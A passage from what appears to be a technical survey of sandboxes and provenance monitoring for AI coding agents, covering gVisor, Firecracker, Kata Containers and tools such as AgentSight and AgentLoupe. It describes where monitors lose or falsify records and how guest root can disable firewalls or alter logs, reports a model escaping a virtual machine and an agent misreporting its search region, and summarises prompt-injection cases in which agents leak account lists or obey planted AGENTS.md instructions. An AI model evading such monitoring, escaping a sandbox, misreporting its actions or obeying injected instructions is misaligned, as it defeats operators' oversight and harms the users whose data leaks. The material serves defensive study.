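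This is strong evidence that gVisor is usable, but the final figure overstates how well it works. The engineers found the faults in the same tasks they used for the final score, so a new set of projects might reveal more. The totals also let results where gVisor did better than runc offset results where it did worse. gVisor did better on one set of 2,438 tasks, which probably reflects unreliable tests more than any advantage of gVisor. In another set, Terminal-Bench 2, all 89 tasks passed under runc, while 84 passed under gVisor before the fixes and 87 afterwards.

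Some of the faults were missing features, such as a call for copying data between files, so programs that used it received an error. Another fault kept tmux, a common terminal program, in a loop that used 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. Slower system calls also exposed timing errors already in the software. For example, one Android build often failed under gVisor because one part of it deleted a folder while another part was still writing there. The build also failed in five of seven runs under runc.

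In September 2026, gVisor gained support for systemd, the program that manages services on most full Linux systems. This required several major additions to the Sentry, which make gVisor more useful but also give attackers more code to search for flaws.

The usual historical reference on gVisor's speed is *The True Cost of Containing*, a 2019 USENIX paper by Young and colleagues. Edera, which sells a rival product, summarises its result as system calls running 2 to 11 times slower than normal, depending on the call and the interception mechanism. gVisor then used ptrace by default, so these figures are for a design its developers have since replaced. File handling has also changed. Ranjan found that moving root file system changes into the Sentry halved gVisor's overhead when building a C++ library. In an artificial stress test, the time fell from 262.79 seconds to 3.18, though Ranjan warns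 against expecting similar gains in real programs.

In more recent measurements from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. These agents spent most of their time waiting for a language model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so the connection delay added at most 1% to each wait. The slower file reads would affect a coding agent more if it compiles software or installs thousands of small files. *Locked In, Leaked Out* also found that memory allocation was slower under gVisor than under runc even before the neighbours started, because the Sentry adds a second layer of address translation.

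### The example script in a host trace

In this example, the operator has mounted the folder containing data.csv, and the script writes report.txt to the container's own root file system. gVisor runs with Systrap and its other default settings. The table compares what an ordinary system call trace on the host and gVisor's own monitoring can each record.

| Effect | Ordinary trace on the host | gVisor's runtime monitoring |
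|---|---|---|
| Reads data.csv | The Sentry opens and reads a file with that name | The script's process and the file's full path |
| Starts a child process | At most, a new gVisor process appears | The child's program path and arguments, and which process started it |
| Writes report.txt | Perhaps nothing, beyond changes to one large file | The script's process, the file's full path and, if the operator chooses, the data |
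| Sends an HTTPS request | The Sentry writes packets to its socket | The process that made the connection, but not the decrypted contents |

File names appear in the host's trace only when the Sentry or the Gofer has to open a separate host file. The host stores report.txt as an unnamed part of the large file that holds everything the sandbox has written. An investigator can see that large file grow, but the names and folders are stored in the file system inside the Sentry.

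Process names are less visible from the host. The Sentry loads each new program itself, and its filter forbids the host call for running one, so the host's trace has no such call with the program's path and arguments. Many monitoring tools rely on that call. An operator could perhaps still infer that something started in the sandbox, because gVisor's *package systrap* states that, under the default mechanism, each new address space creates a child process on the host. gVisor's introduction is therefore slightly too simple when it says that the sandbox's processes are not real host processes and that a process list on the host will not show them.

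The web request leaves better evidence because its packets carry a destination address and port. A recorder at the network edge captures as much as it would for an ordinary container, but the recorder cannot connect the packets to the script because all of the sandbox's traffic leaves through the Sentry.

This creates a problem for designs that add gVisor but rely on existing monitoring. Podala Narasimha's framework for agents on Kubernetes offers gVisor as one way to isolate generated code and uses eBPF tools to monitor what runs. With gVisor in place, those tools still record useful facts about the Sentry, including any forbidden call it attempts, but the operator needs records from gVisor itself to see what the script did.

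### Exporting the sandbox's own events

The Sentry handles the script's calls before they become anonymous host operations, so gVisor's runtime monitoring sends events from the Sentry to a collector, a separate program outside the sandbox. gVisor's *seccheck* (2025) lists 973 trace points, places in the Sentry's code that can produce an event. Most mark the start or end of a system call, and others record events such as a container starting.

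In an example from the documentation, a shell script repeatedly prints a line and waits five seconds. The first event shows a process named bash, with ID 1, requesting a new process. The next event gives the new process's ID, 110. Process 110 then runs `/bin/sleep` with the argument 5, and its name changes from bash to sleep. These events provide the links that a provenance graph needs, and they use the sandbox's own process IDs and names.

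The operator chooses which trace points to turn on and which details each event includes. Details that are large or slow to collect, such as the full path of an open file or the data a program reads or writes, are off by default. gVisor can also record a cryptographic hash of each program that starts. When an agent writes its own programs, the hash is more informative than a file name because an investigator can use it to check whether two sandboxes ran identical code.

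Monitoring attached to a running sandbox misses anything the script did earlier. If monitoring starts with the sandbox, the documentation guarantees that it misses no trace points, but events can still be lost on the way to the collector. When the collector stops responding, the Sentry retries a limited number of times, then drops the event and counts the loss. More retries reduce losses but can slow the script considerably. An investigator should check the count of dropped events and the list of enabled trace points before treating the absence of an event as evidence that it didn't happen.

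### How far to trust the record

Even code with full administrator rights inside the sandbox cannot simply edit this record, because the Sentry produces it and the collector stores it outside. The record is therefore better evidence than a log kept by a program running beside the script, but it is still only as reliable as the Sentry. According to gVisor's instructions, a collector must be built as if an attacker has already taken over the Sentry. It must "never trust input" from the Sentry, and it has to check every message and limit the size of every field.

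These checks protect the collector from attack, but a well-formed event can still be false. An attacker who controls the Sentry can invent or omit later events and falsify the count of dropped events, but can't change events that the collector stored before the attack. Unlike an attacker who has taken over the host's kernel from a container, this attacker is still bound by the restrictions on the Sentry, so the host's trace and the network records may still be accurate. An operator can compare them with the Sentry's events. If the network edge recorded a large upload but the event stream shows no connection at that time, one of the records is wrong.

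One collector can serve many sandboxes, so it has to keep their events separate. Each sandbox has its own connection to the collector, which prevents a hostile sandbox from corrupting another's stream. Events can also carry a container ID if the operator enables that field, but the Sentry fills it in, so a compromised Sentry could supply a false ID. The connection identifies an event's sandbox more reliably, provided the operator records which sandbox opened it.

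gVisor (2022) adds that the monitoring can separate processes started inside a container from those that someone outside told it to run. This could be useful where an agent's controlling program stays outside the sandbox and sends in commands, as in AISI's tests. An investigator could distinguish the command that the agent issued from the processes that the command then started.

gVisor can also save the sandbox itself. Its checkpoint command writes every process, open file and network socket to disk, together with the application's memory. In tests that gVisor's developers published in November 2026, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from disk took 939 milliseconds. They present the feature as a way to pause work and resume it, possibly on another machine. An operator could also use it to keep a suspicious sandbox for investigation before deleting it. The checkpoint would preserve data in memory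 that stopping a container normally destroys, but it would hold only the state at that moment, without the steps that led to it.

Falco, the open-source monitor, no longer supports gVisor's event stream. In 2022, gVisor's developers said that all of Falco's rules and tools worked with it. Falco's maintainers explained in the 0.43.0 announcement that few people seemed to use the gVisor support, that it was a burden to maintain, and that gVisor did not provide all the information needed for every type of Falco event. They removed it in version 0.44.0, which Falco (2026) dates to 26 May. An operator who upgrades to that version therefore needs another collector for gVisor events.

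The sample configuration in *gVisor support*, from the security company Upwind, records new processes and the programs they run, but it does not turn on events for files or network connections. With those settings, the operator would have a record of the example's child process but not of data.csv, report.txt or the web request.

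## Firecracker and other microVMs, which give each sandbox its own kernel

Because a microVM's guest has its own kernel, the host only has to supply memory, processor time, a disk and a network connection. This exposes much less of the host to attack than a container does, but the host also records much less about the script.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code in response to events. According to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, existing virtualisation software did not suit these short jobs. Before Firecracker, Lambda ran each function in a container and gave each customer separate virtual machines. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, explain that this made it hard to fill machines efficiently, and that AWS wanted both the security of virtual machines and the low overhead of containers.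 Firecracker has run Lambda functions since 2018. Prasakis notes that E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for AI agents, also use microVMs.

### How the guest's kernel runs

Hardware virtualisation is a set of processor features, such as Intel's VT-x, that let a whole operating system run as a guest. The guest's kernel runs directly on the processor and manages its own processes and memory as usual. But the processor translates every memory address a second time, using tables that the host controls, so no guest address leads to the host's memory or another guest's. If the guest attempts an operation that needs the host, the processor pauses the guest and returns control to the host, which is called a VM exit.

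KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is the part of the Linux kernel that sets up these tables. It handles some of the exits itself and passes others to the virtual machine monitor. QEMU, a large and flexible program, has long been the usual monitor for KVM. Firecracker replaces QEMU but still uses KVM, and each microVM has its own Firecracker process.

When the example script reads data.csv, it calls the guest's kernel to open the file. The kernel checks the permissions and finds which disk blocks hold the contents. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the kernel returns them without involving the host. Otherwise it writes a request for those blocks into memory that Firecracker can also read, then signals Firecracker. Firecracker reads the matching part of the disk image, a large file on the host, and puts the data in the guest's memory. The request follows an open standard called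 virtio and contains block numbers, but not the name of the file or the process reading it.

### A short list of devices

In 2020, Firecracker emulated a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU offered more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound. Every emulated device is host code that processes input from the guest, so leaving one out removes a possible route for an attack. Firecracker's device code was also short. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and the disk took about 1,400.

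Firecracker's developers also chose not to share host folders with the guest, because a shared folder would let the guest send requests to the host's file system code, which is large and complicated. A disk only lets the guest read and write numbered blocks.

Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker 0.20.0 with QEMU 4.2.0. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU had more than 1.4 million. Firecracker added about 3 MB of memory to each virtual machine, whatever the machine's size, while QEMU added about 131 MB. A Firecracker microVM booted in less than 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 a second.

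A coding agent that needs a full Linux installation will exceed these figures for startup time and memory. The boot test used a cut-down kernel, no network card and a first program that did almost nothing. The kernel that came with Ubuntu 18.04 took another 900 milliseconds, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. The memory figure covers only the Firecracker process and excludes the guest's kernel, which uses part of the memory that the operator assigned to the microVM.

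The device list has grown since then. According to its release notes, Firecracker 1.14.0 added persistent-memory devices and a way to give a running microVM more memory. Version 1.16.0 includes a developer preview that lets operators add and remove disks and network cards while a microVM runs. The preview uses PCI, the standard connection for devices in a PC, which was deliberately left out of the 2020 design.

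INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a high-severity fault in Firecracker's PCI code. Someone with root privileges inside the guest could crash the Firecracker process and, under further conditions, might be able to run code on the host. Threat models for agents usually assume that hostile code has root inside its sandbox, so the root requirement would not rule out an attack. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the fault. One fault is little evidence of how Firecracker compares with other sandboxes, but it shows that the small code base of 2020 is an imperfect guide to the software operators install now.

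### The jailer around the monitor

A separate program, the jailer, restricts the Firecracker process before the guest boots, so that an attacker who uses such a fault to take over the process still cannot do much with it.

The jailer starts with enough privileges to set up the restrictions. It gives the process its own namespaces for processes and networking, and a root directory that contains only the Firecracker program, the host's virtual network device, some cgroup controls and the files this microVM needs, such as its disk image. It then gives up its privileges and launches Firecracker as an unprivileged process under a seccomp filter. The same Linux features confine containers, but the rules for Firecracker can be far stricter than those for a container that has to run anything, because Firecracker is one small program whose needs the developers know in advance.

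Published counts of the permitted system calls vary. Agache and colleagues reported 24, plus 30 kinds of device-control request, most of them for KVM. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) counted 36 for version 0.19.1, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 55 in 2026. The versions differ and the counting methods may too, so the growth could be smaller than it looks. All three counts are well below the 250 or more that Docker's default filter permits. Firecracker's filter also checks call arguments, which blocks unexpected uses of a permitted call.

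Firecracker can run without the jailer, and a fault in Firecracker would then expose more of the host.

### What the operator has to trust

The operator does not have to trust the guest's kernel. If that kernel had the Copy Fail fault, the script could use it to become root inside the microVM, which the threat model already allows. Unlike a script in a container, it could not use the fault to alter file data in the host's memory, because the guest's kernel keeps copies of files in its own memory. The operator can therefore also leave every Linux feature switched on in the guest. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in a microVM, apart from programs that needed particular hardware.

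The operator has to trust the processor and its firmware, the host's kernel, Firecracker, and the programs that create and control microVMs. KVM alone had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, more than twice as many as Firecracker. Firecracker also leaves disk access, scheduling and memory management to the host's kernel. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this increases how much code the operator must trust, but argue that the Linux components have had decades of use and that reimplementing them would have taken a lot of work. According to Firecracker's README, the safety of running different customers' microVMs together depends on "a well configured Linux host operating system".

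The operator sets each microVM's memory and number of processor cores. Firecracker can also limit the rate of disk and network traffic, and it enforces those limits outside the guest, where the script can't change them. Cgroups on the host give finer control over processor time. These limits guarantee each microVM a fair share only if the host has enough resources for all of them. AWS deliberately allocates more than its machines have, because most functions are idle at any moment. It had tested allocating more than 20 times the available processor time and memory, and allocated up to 10 times in production. That ratio would be unwise for an operator whose agents all start compiling at once.

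### Side channels

Two microVMs with separate kernels may still share a processor's caches and other internal parts, which can leak information from one to the other. Agache and colleagues include protection from such leaks among Lambda's requirements, but the operator of the host has to do much of the work. Firecracker's guidance for production hosts includes these steps:

- Turn off simultaneous multithreading, which runs two streams of instructions on one core at the same time.
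- Check that the host kernel's protections against known processor flaws are on.
- Turn off swap, which moves memory to disk, and samepage merging, which stores identical pages of memory only once.
- Avoid sharing files between microVMs.
- Choose hardware that resists Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one part of memory changes data in another.

AWS takes all of these steps for Lambda. Some reduce performance, and some have side effects. When AWS moved Lambda to machines without multithreading, the change in timing revealed minor bugs in its own developer tools and in a widely used Apache library. Agache and colleagues accept that operators with less demanding needs may skip some steps. A company that runs agents for competing customers on one machine has much more reason to take every step than a developer running one microVM on a laptop, although the laptop's secrets still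 share a processor with the agent's code.

Firecracker does not address leaks through power use or temperature, which AWS handles elsewhere in its systems. Outside researchers have since challenged the claim that Firecracker protects functions in different microVMs from side channels. That protection seems to come from the host settings that Firecracker makes possible, from the processor, and from later updates to both.

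### How much host code still runs

Anjali and colleagues tested whether moving work out of the host's kernel reduces how much kernel code runs. They used Linux 5.4.13 and a tool that records which lines of the kernel's source code run, and how often. They ran four small test programs, which exercised the processor, the network, memory and file writing, for ten minutes each directly on the host, in a Docker container, in gVisor and in Firecracker. To exclude background activity, they also recorded an idle machine for ten minutes and counted a line only if it ran more often during the test.

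The table shows how many of the kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once across the four tests.

| Where the programs ran | Kernel lines run | Share of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the host | 63,163 | 7.83% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% |
| Linux container | 90,595 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% |

No sandbox reduced the amount of host kernel code used to run the same programs. Firecracker used about 23% more lines than running without a sandbox, even though its guest had its own kernel. It used about 15% fewer lines than a container, so a microVM may still have an advantage over one. gVisor used slightly more lines than a container, even though the Sentry, its user-space kernel, answered the programs' system calls.

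The extra lines come from isolating the program. In these tests, Firecracker and gVisor both used KVM, which a program running directly on the host doesn't need. In the processor test, Firecracker used 2,550 more lines of KVM's code for Intel-type processors than gVisor did, mostly to emulate hardware. The new lines were often extra conditions inside functions that ran anyway. But Firecracker used the least of the host's networking code, because its packets left the guest already assembled. It also skipped the host code for layered container file systems, because the guest's whole disk was one host file.

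Separate kernels had a much larger effect on how often host code ran. In the memory test, the host ran its main function for mapping memory more than a million times with the container, 5,382 times with gVisor and 3,741 times with Firecracker. The coverage measure misses this difference because a line that runs once at start-up counts the same as one that runs a million times.

The code that ran in these tests also differs from the code an attacker could reach. The test programs behaved normally and used few of Linux's features. An attacker would look for unusual features, and a container lets them try most of these directly on the host's kernel. A Firecracker guest can't make system calls to the host. It can only run instructions that KVM has to handle, or send requests to Firecracker's few devices, which then cause a limited set of host calls. The gap between what ran in the test and what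 an attacker could run is therefore probably much larger for the container, and the table doesn't show it. Conversely, some of the lines that Firecracker used ran during start-up, before any of the agent's code.

Some lines of code are also more likely than others to contain a fault. Agache and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine monitor mostly uses such code. This favours Firecracker, but it applies less to KVM's emulation code, which ordinary programs never use. Anjali and colleagues describe their own coverage results from small tests as only a hint about security, and recommend measuring all the code that each sandbox makes available.

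Later comparisons have measured different things. *Comparative Performance Study of Lightweight Hypervisors Used*, from 2021, compares the speed of Docker, Kata Containers, gVisor, Firecracker and QEMU. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's traces from 2026 count system calls, but a single call can run a few lines of kernel code or thousands. A new line count would be useful because the 2020 order may no longer hold. gVisor now intercepts calls and opens files differently, Firecracker has more devices, and the 2020 counts for the container and gVisor differed by less than 1%.

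### Kata Containers and two designs for coding agents

Firecracker runs virtual machines but does not download container images or schedule work across a cluster. Kata Containers, an open-source project, connects virtual machines to the usual container tools, so operators can keep using the same images and commands. Under Kubernetes, it gives each pod, a group of containers that run together, its own virtual machine. A helper program inside that machine starts the containers on instructions from the host. Kata can use several virtual machine monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, and the number of devices the guest can attack depends on which one the operator uses. Containers in the same pod share the guest's kernel, so only container isolation separates them from each other.

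SideKernel, which Prasakis designed for coding agents on Apple computers, uses Apple's Virtualization framework instead of KVM. The guest runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata project, and the first program to start in it is a helper written in Rust. SideKernel automatically shares the developer's current folder with the guest, and the agent can read, change or delete anything in it. A proxy on the host holds the login details for the language model and adds them to the agent's requests, so the guest does not have to store them.

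Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests, each checking for a built-in way to do a common task. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel passed more of the file-sharing tests than Docker Sandboxes (8 of 9, against 6) but fewer of the networking tests (3 of 5, against 5). These tests measure convenience, and Prasakis wrote SideKernel and designed the tests. SideKernel has had no formal security review and keeps no log of processes, files or outside addresses. Docker Sandboxes was the only one of the five to list the domains a sandbox had contacted.

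Convenience matters to security because a sandbox can't protect people who leave it off. Of the 33 people in Prasakis's informal survey who had used a sandbox for a coding agent, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set everything up again, and seven found file sharing hard or slow. Sharing a folder by default solves the file-sharing problem, but it removes some isolation from the files that the agent is most likely to damage.

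*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM-Agent, a heavier design for a small research group. It gives the agent a full Ubuntu desktop with administrator rights in an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine. The host shares its clipboard with the guest so that developers can copy login links out, but it shares no folders or physical devices. Nagashima recommends one virtual machine for each project, so that a compromised agent can reach only that project's code and credentials. After a compromise, the owner can delete and replace the machine, but has to revoke any stolen access tokens separately.

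KVM-Agent's default firewall runs inside the guest, so an agent with administrator rights can turn it off. Nagashima states that any network rule meant to withstand a hostile guest has to run outside it. The paper has no measurements of KVM-Agent itself, but it cites other studies in which the Linux kernel compiled under KVM at 95.9% of normal speed and a set of processor-heavy programs had 6% overhead. Most developers would hardly notice this slowdown, but they would probably notice the memory that a second desktop uses.

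In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported that an AI model with strong hacking abilities had escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times. KVM-Agent also uses QEMU and KVM, while Firecracker uses KVM without QEMU. A virtual machine is still a stronger boundary than a container, but it may not always hold when operators give capable models administrator rights in a guest.

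### The example script as the host records it

In this version of the example, the script runs in a Firecracker microVM with data.csv and report.txt on the guest's disk. The operator has installed no monitoring inside the guest.

| Effect | What the host can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data.csv | Firecracker reads part of the disk image, or nothing happens | The file's name and the process that read it |
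| Starts a child process | Perhaps a change in processor use | The program, its arguments and the fact that a process started |
| Writes report.txt | Firecracker writes to part of the disk image, possibly some time later | The file's name and the process that wrote it |
| Sends an HTTPS request | Packets with a destination address and port, their time and their size | The process that sent them, the full web address and the contents |

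Each microVM appears in the host's process list as a single Firecracker process. AWS's engineers found this useful because they could measure a microVM's resource use or shut it down with ordinary Linux tools. But the list doesn't change when the script starts its child process, which exists only in the guest kernel's tables. At most, the microVM looks busier from the host.

A host trace can miss many reads of data.csv, because the guest can read its own copy of the file in memory without fetching data from the host. When Anjali and colleagues cleared the host's copy of a file from memory but left the guest's, the guest could still read the file at close to the speed of memory. Writes may appear in the trace late, because the guest's kernel can collect changes in memory before sending them to the disk.

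Network traffic is the best of the four records. Every packet must leave through a virtual network device on the host, and the operator can give each microVM its own device. The host can then record the destination and volume of the script's request and attribute them to the right microVM, even if many microVMs share one public address. The operator can also place a firewall or proxy there, out of the script's reach. The contents of the traffic stay hidden unless the proxy decrypts them, as with a container.

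An operator can identify a microVM more easily than what happened inside it. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process and usually its own disk image and network device, so the operator only needs to record which ones belong together and when. Lambda keeps a microVM for up to 12 hours and runs the same function in it many times, one call at a time. But if an agent platform reused a microVM this way for separate tasks, the host's records would show which microVM sent a packet, and the operator could match the packet to a task only by its time. Copies restored from the same snapshot can also start with the same internal identifiers, which complicates identification further.

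### Recovering file and process names

An investigator can recover many file names after the run if the operator kept the disk image. Software that understands the guest's file system can open a copy of the image and find a file such as report.txt, with its contents, owner and time of last change. A container's writable layer offers similar evidence. The image shows the final state of the files but not which process wrote them, and code with root privileges in the guest could have changed the clock that produced the times. The image also lacks any changes that the guest's kernel had not yet sent to the disk.

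Sharing a folder with the guest lets the host see some file names during the run. SideKernel uses VirtioFS, which sends the host requests for files instead of requests for disk blocks. A monitor on the host could therefore record that the guest opened data.csv in the shared folder, but not which guest process opened it. SideKernel doesn't include such a monitor. Sharing a folder also lets hostile code send requests to the host software that handles files, a risk that Firecracker's developers wanted to avoid.

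Processes are harder to observe from the host. The host controls all of the guest's memory, so a tool on the host can read it and find the guest kernel's list of running processes, a technique called virtual machine introspection. The tool needs an exact description of how that version of the kernel arranges its data, which is manageable if the operator supplies the same kernel to every microVM. A tool that reads the list every few seconds can miss a child process that lasts for half a second. The list is also unreliable if code in the guest gains full control of the kernel, because that code can change the kernel's data.

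A monitoring program inside the guest is a simpler way to get these names. It can send each record to the host over a network connection or a virtual socket, which is a direct channel between guest and host. Nagashima warns that logs the guest's administrator can change are "not a tamper-evident audit trail", and KVM-Agent's own logs can be changed in this way. Sending records out immediately protects only those that leave before an attacker takes control.

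The program that receives these records on the host has to expect hostile input, as gVisor's collector does. Lambda uses a similar connection to exchange requests and results between a small program in each microVM and a manager on the host. Agache and colleagues treat these messages as important to security because the manager serves every customer on the machine.

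## AgentSight and later tools that link an agent's requests to system events

A monitor in the host's kernel can show that a process deleted a folder, but not why. The agent's framework, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, may have logged the command that the model requested. But if the agent was running several commands at once, neither log shows which one deleted the folder, or whether the user's request or a line in a web page led to that command.

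The framework's log may also depend on what the agent reports about itself. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn. They propose checking an agent's reports against independent records of its tool calls, shell commands and file changes.

AgentSight, an open-source tool from 2025, copies the agent's conversation with the model from outside the agent's program, records what the agent's processes do, and matches the two. It does not need the agent's own log. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the distance between an agent's intent and its actions on the machine a "semantic gap". This gap is wider than the one between disk blocks and file names.

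### Capturing both sides

An eBPF program is attached to a point in code and runs each time execution reaches that point. AgentSight attaches some of these programs, called probes, to the agent's encryption library and others to the kernel.

An agent normally communicates with a hosted model over an encrypted connection. Its program sends text by calling `SSL_write` in a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts it, and gets the decrypted reply by calling `SSL_read`. AgentSight has probes on both functions, so it can copy the text just before encryption and just after decryption. Unlike the proxy that Sandlock uses to inspect web traffic, this method needs no extra certificate. A model's reply often arrives in many small pieces, which a program outside the kernel puts back together.

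On the system side, AgentSight uses one probe to record each program that a process starts, and from these records it builds a tree of the agent's process and its descendants. Other probes watch individual system calls, including those that open files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree. The system calls named in the paper would show that the example script opened report.txt, but not what it wrote there.

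### Matching a reply to its effects

AgentSight works out which reply led to which event by checking whether the event came from a process descended from the agent's, whether it followed a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the arguments of a system call.

Suppose an agent runs directly on the host, and the model's reply tells it to run the example script with `python3 make_report.py`. The table separates what the probes observe from what AgentSight has to infer.

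| Step | What the probes observe | What AgentSight infers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | The text, including the command, and the process that received it | Nothing yet |
| Command | A descendant of the agent's process starts Python with that file name | This reply led to the command, because the time and the text match |
| Reads data.csv | The script's process opens the file | The same reply led to this, because the script is the matched command |
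| Starts a child process | The child's program, its arguments and its parent | The same reply led to this, because the child descends from the script |
| Writes report.txt | The script's process opens the file | The same reply led to this, as with data.csv |
| Sends an HTTPS request | The script's process connects to a network address | The same reply led to this, as with data.csv |

Matching the command to the right reply matters most. The kernel's records of which process did what tie the later events to the script, so if AgentSight matches the command to the wrong reply, it also assigns everything the script did to that reply. Mistakes are more likely when an agent works on several things at once. If two sub-agents run the same test command within half a second, the process ancestry, timing and text can fit both replies.

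Timing also helps only with what the script does at the start. If the script works for ten seconds before sending its web request, the request falls well outside the time window, and AgentSight has to rely on process ancestry.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they did not measure how often the matches are right, so it would be safer to treat each match as a good lead than as proof.

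After matching, AgentSight sends the combined trace to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. An investigator should keep this assessment separate from the events, since it is one model's interpretation of them.

### Overhead and three case studies

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, studying a code repository took 3.4% longer (132.33 seconds instead of 127.98), writing code took 4.9% longer, and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer. The paper bases its claim of less than 3% overhead on the average of 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The coding task slowed by only 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

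Another team later found the same average overhead. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AgentSight on a different machine with a newer model and similar tasks. They measured overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which average 2.9%.

The evidence that AgentSight detects problems comes from three case studies. In the first, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which the agent obeyed by sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, which the matching step merged into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

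In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. The second model identified the loop and its cause. The third case followed six coding agents working on one project and produced 3,153 events after matching. These events showed that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a clearer division of roles could save time and money.

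These cases show that the combined record can explain quite different problems. They include only one attack and no set of harmless sessions, so they do not establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

### Labels that outlast the process

Suppose a backup program reads report.txt the day after the script wrote it. The backup program is not a descendant of the agent's process, and it runs after the matching window has closed, so AgentSight would not connect it to the agent's work. This matters if the agent left something harmful in the file.

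AgentLoupe keeps the connection by storing a label in the kernel. It has probes on the same encryption functions as AgentSight, and recognises messages to and from a model by keywords near their start. When an agent's process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives it a number and attaches that number to the part of the process that sent it. The number then spreads by fixed rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's number.
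- A file receives the number of a process that writes to it.
- A process receives the number of a file that it opens or runs.
- A network connection carries the number of the process that uses it, and can pass it to a receiving process.

In the example, the script, its child process, report.txt and the web connection might all be labeled 17. The backup program would get the same label when it opened report.txt. AgentLoupe records the label with each event, so the analysis program can group events by label without comparing times or text.

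Labels can also spread too widely, since a single file that many processes read could eventually connect most of the machine to one prompt. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a fresh number, even if the process already has one from a file it has read. It records a cross-reference between the two numbers, so an investigator can follow the influence without treating both prompts as one event. Operators can also make labels expire or exclude noisy sources.

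Bao and colleagues tested this on two attacks that continued after the first process had finished. In one, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a connection that gave remote control of a command line (in the test, the connection went to the same machine). AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and linked the connection to the conversation that had produced the script. That conversation was a chain of five exchanges with the model, so the label seems to identify the whole chain rather than a single reply.

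In the other attack, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session read the file and ran an unauthorised but harmless test command when the user made an ordinary request. The 126 log entries connected the two sessions through that file. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both connections, but they did not run it on these attacks. They list a comparison on the same machine as future work.

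Copying labels makes AgentLoupe slower. The table gives the average of five runs for each task, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.

| Task | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label copying | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

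Copying labels added 7.8 percentage points of overhead to compilation and only 2.8 to studying a repository, as one would expect, since a compiler starts many processes and opens many files. Yet the paper describes compilation as the task where this overhead is smallest.

AgentLoupe observes each contact that spreads a label, so it relies much less on guesswork than AgentSight does. But these contacts, like the links in any provenance graph, show only possible influence. Bao and colleagues call the association "definitive", yet they acknowledge they have not measured how often labels spread too far or miss a real connection.

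*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but does not capture any conversation with the model. A process that opens a marked file receives the mark only if it successfully reads data from the file. When a child process ends, its parent also receives the child's mark, even if the parent never used the child's output. This second rule creates some false links, which Cui and colleagues accept so that they don't lose track of short-lived processes.

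Both versions of Agent-Warden reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs on each of two types of processor. The researchers had defined that chain in advance using Agent-Warden's own rules, so the result shows that the software applies those rules consistently, not that the links are true. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. Its file marks exist only in memory, so a restart erases them. AgentLoupe's labels are also in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them too unless an operator had saved the earlier log.

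### Leaving uncertain links out

Linking a command to the wrong process can blame the wrong agent. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) consider this a greater danger than a missing link, which leaves a question open. Their tool makes no link when more than one process fits the command.

ExecWeave collects the agent's requests from the agent software, through add-ons for products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It records system events without eBPF, by taking regular snapshots of running processes and network connections and listening for notifications that files have changed. This works on Windows, macOS and Linux. On Linux, it can instead use strace, a tool that follows the system calls of chosen processes.

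When the agent software reports a command, ExecWeave looks for processes that started within the next three seconds and have a matching program name or arguments. It stops looking earlier if the command finishes or the agent issues another. If *s* is the reported command and *K*(*s*) is the set of observed processes that fit it, the rule for the link φ(*s*) is:

φ(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}; otherwise, no link.

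If the example script's Python process is the only one that fits, ExecWeave links it to the command and marks the link as inferred, not causal. If two processes fit, it does not choose the one that started sooner.

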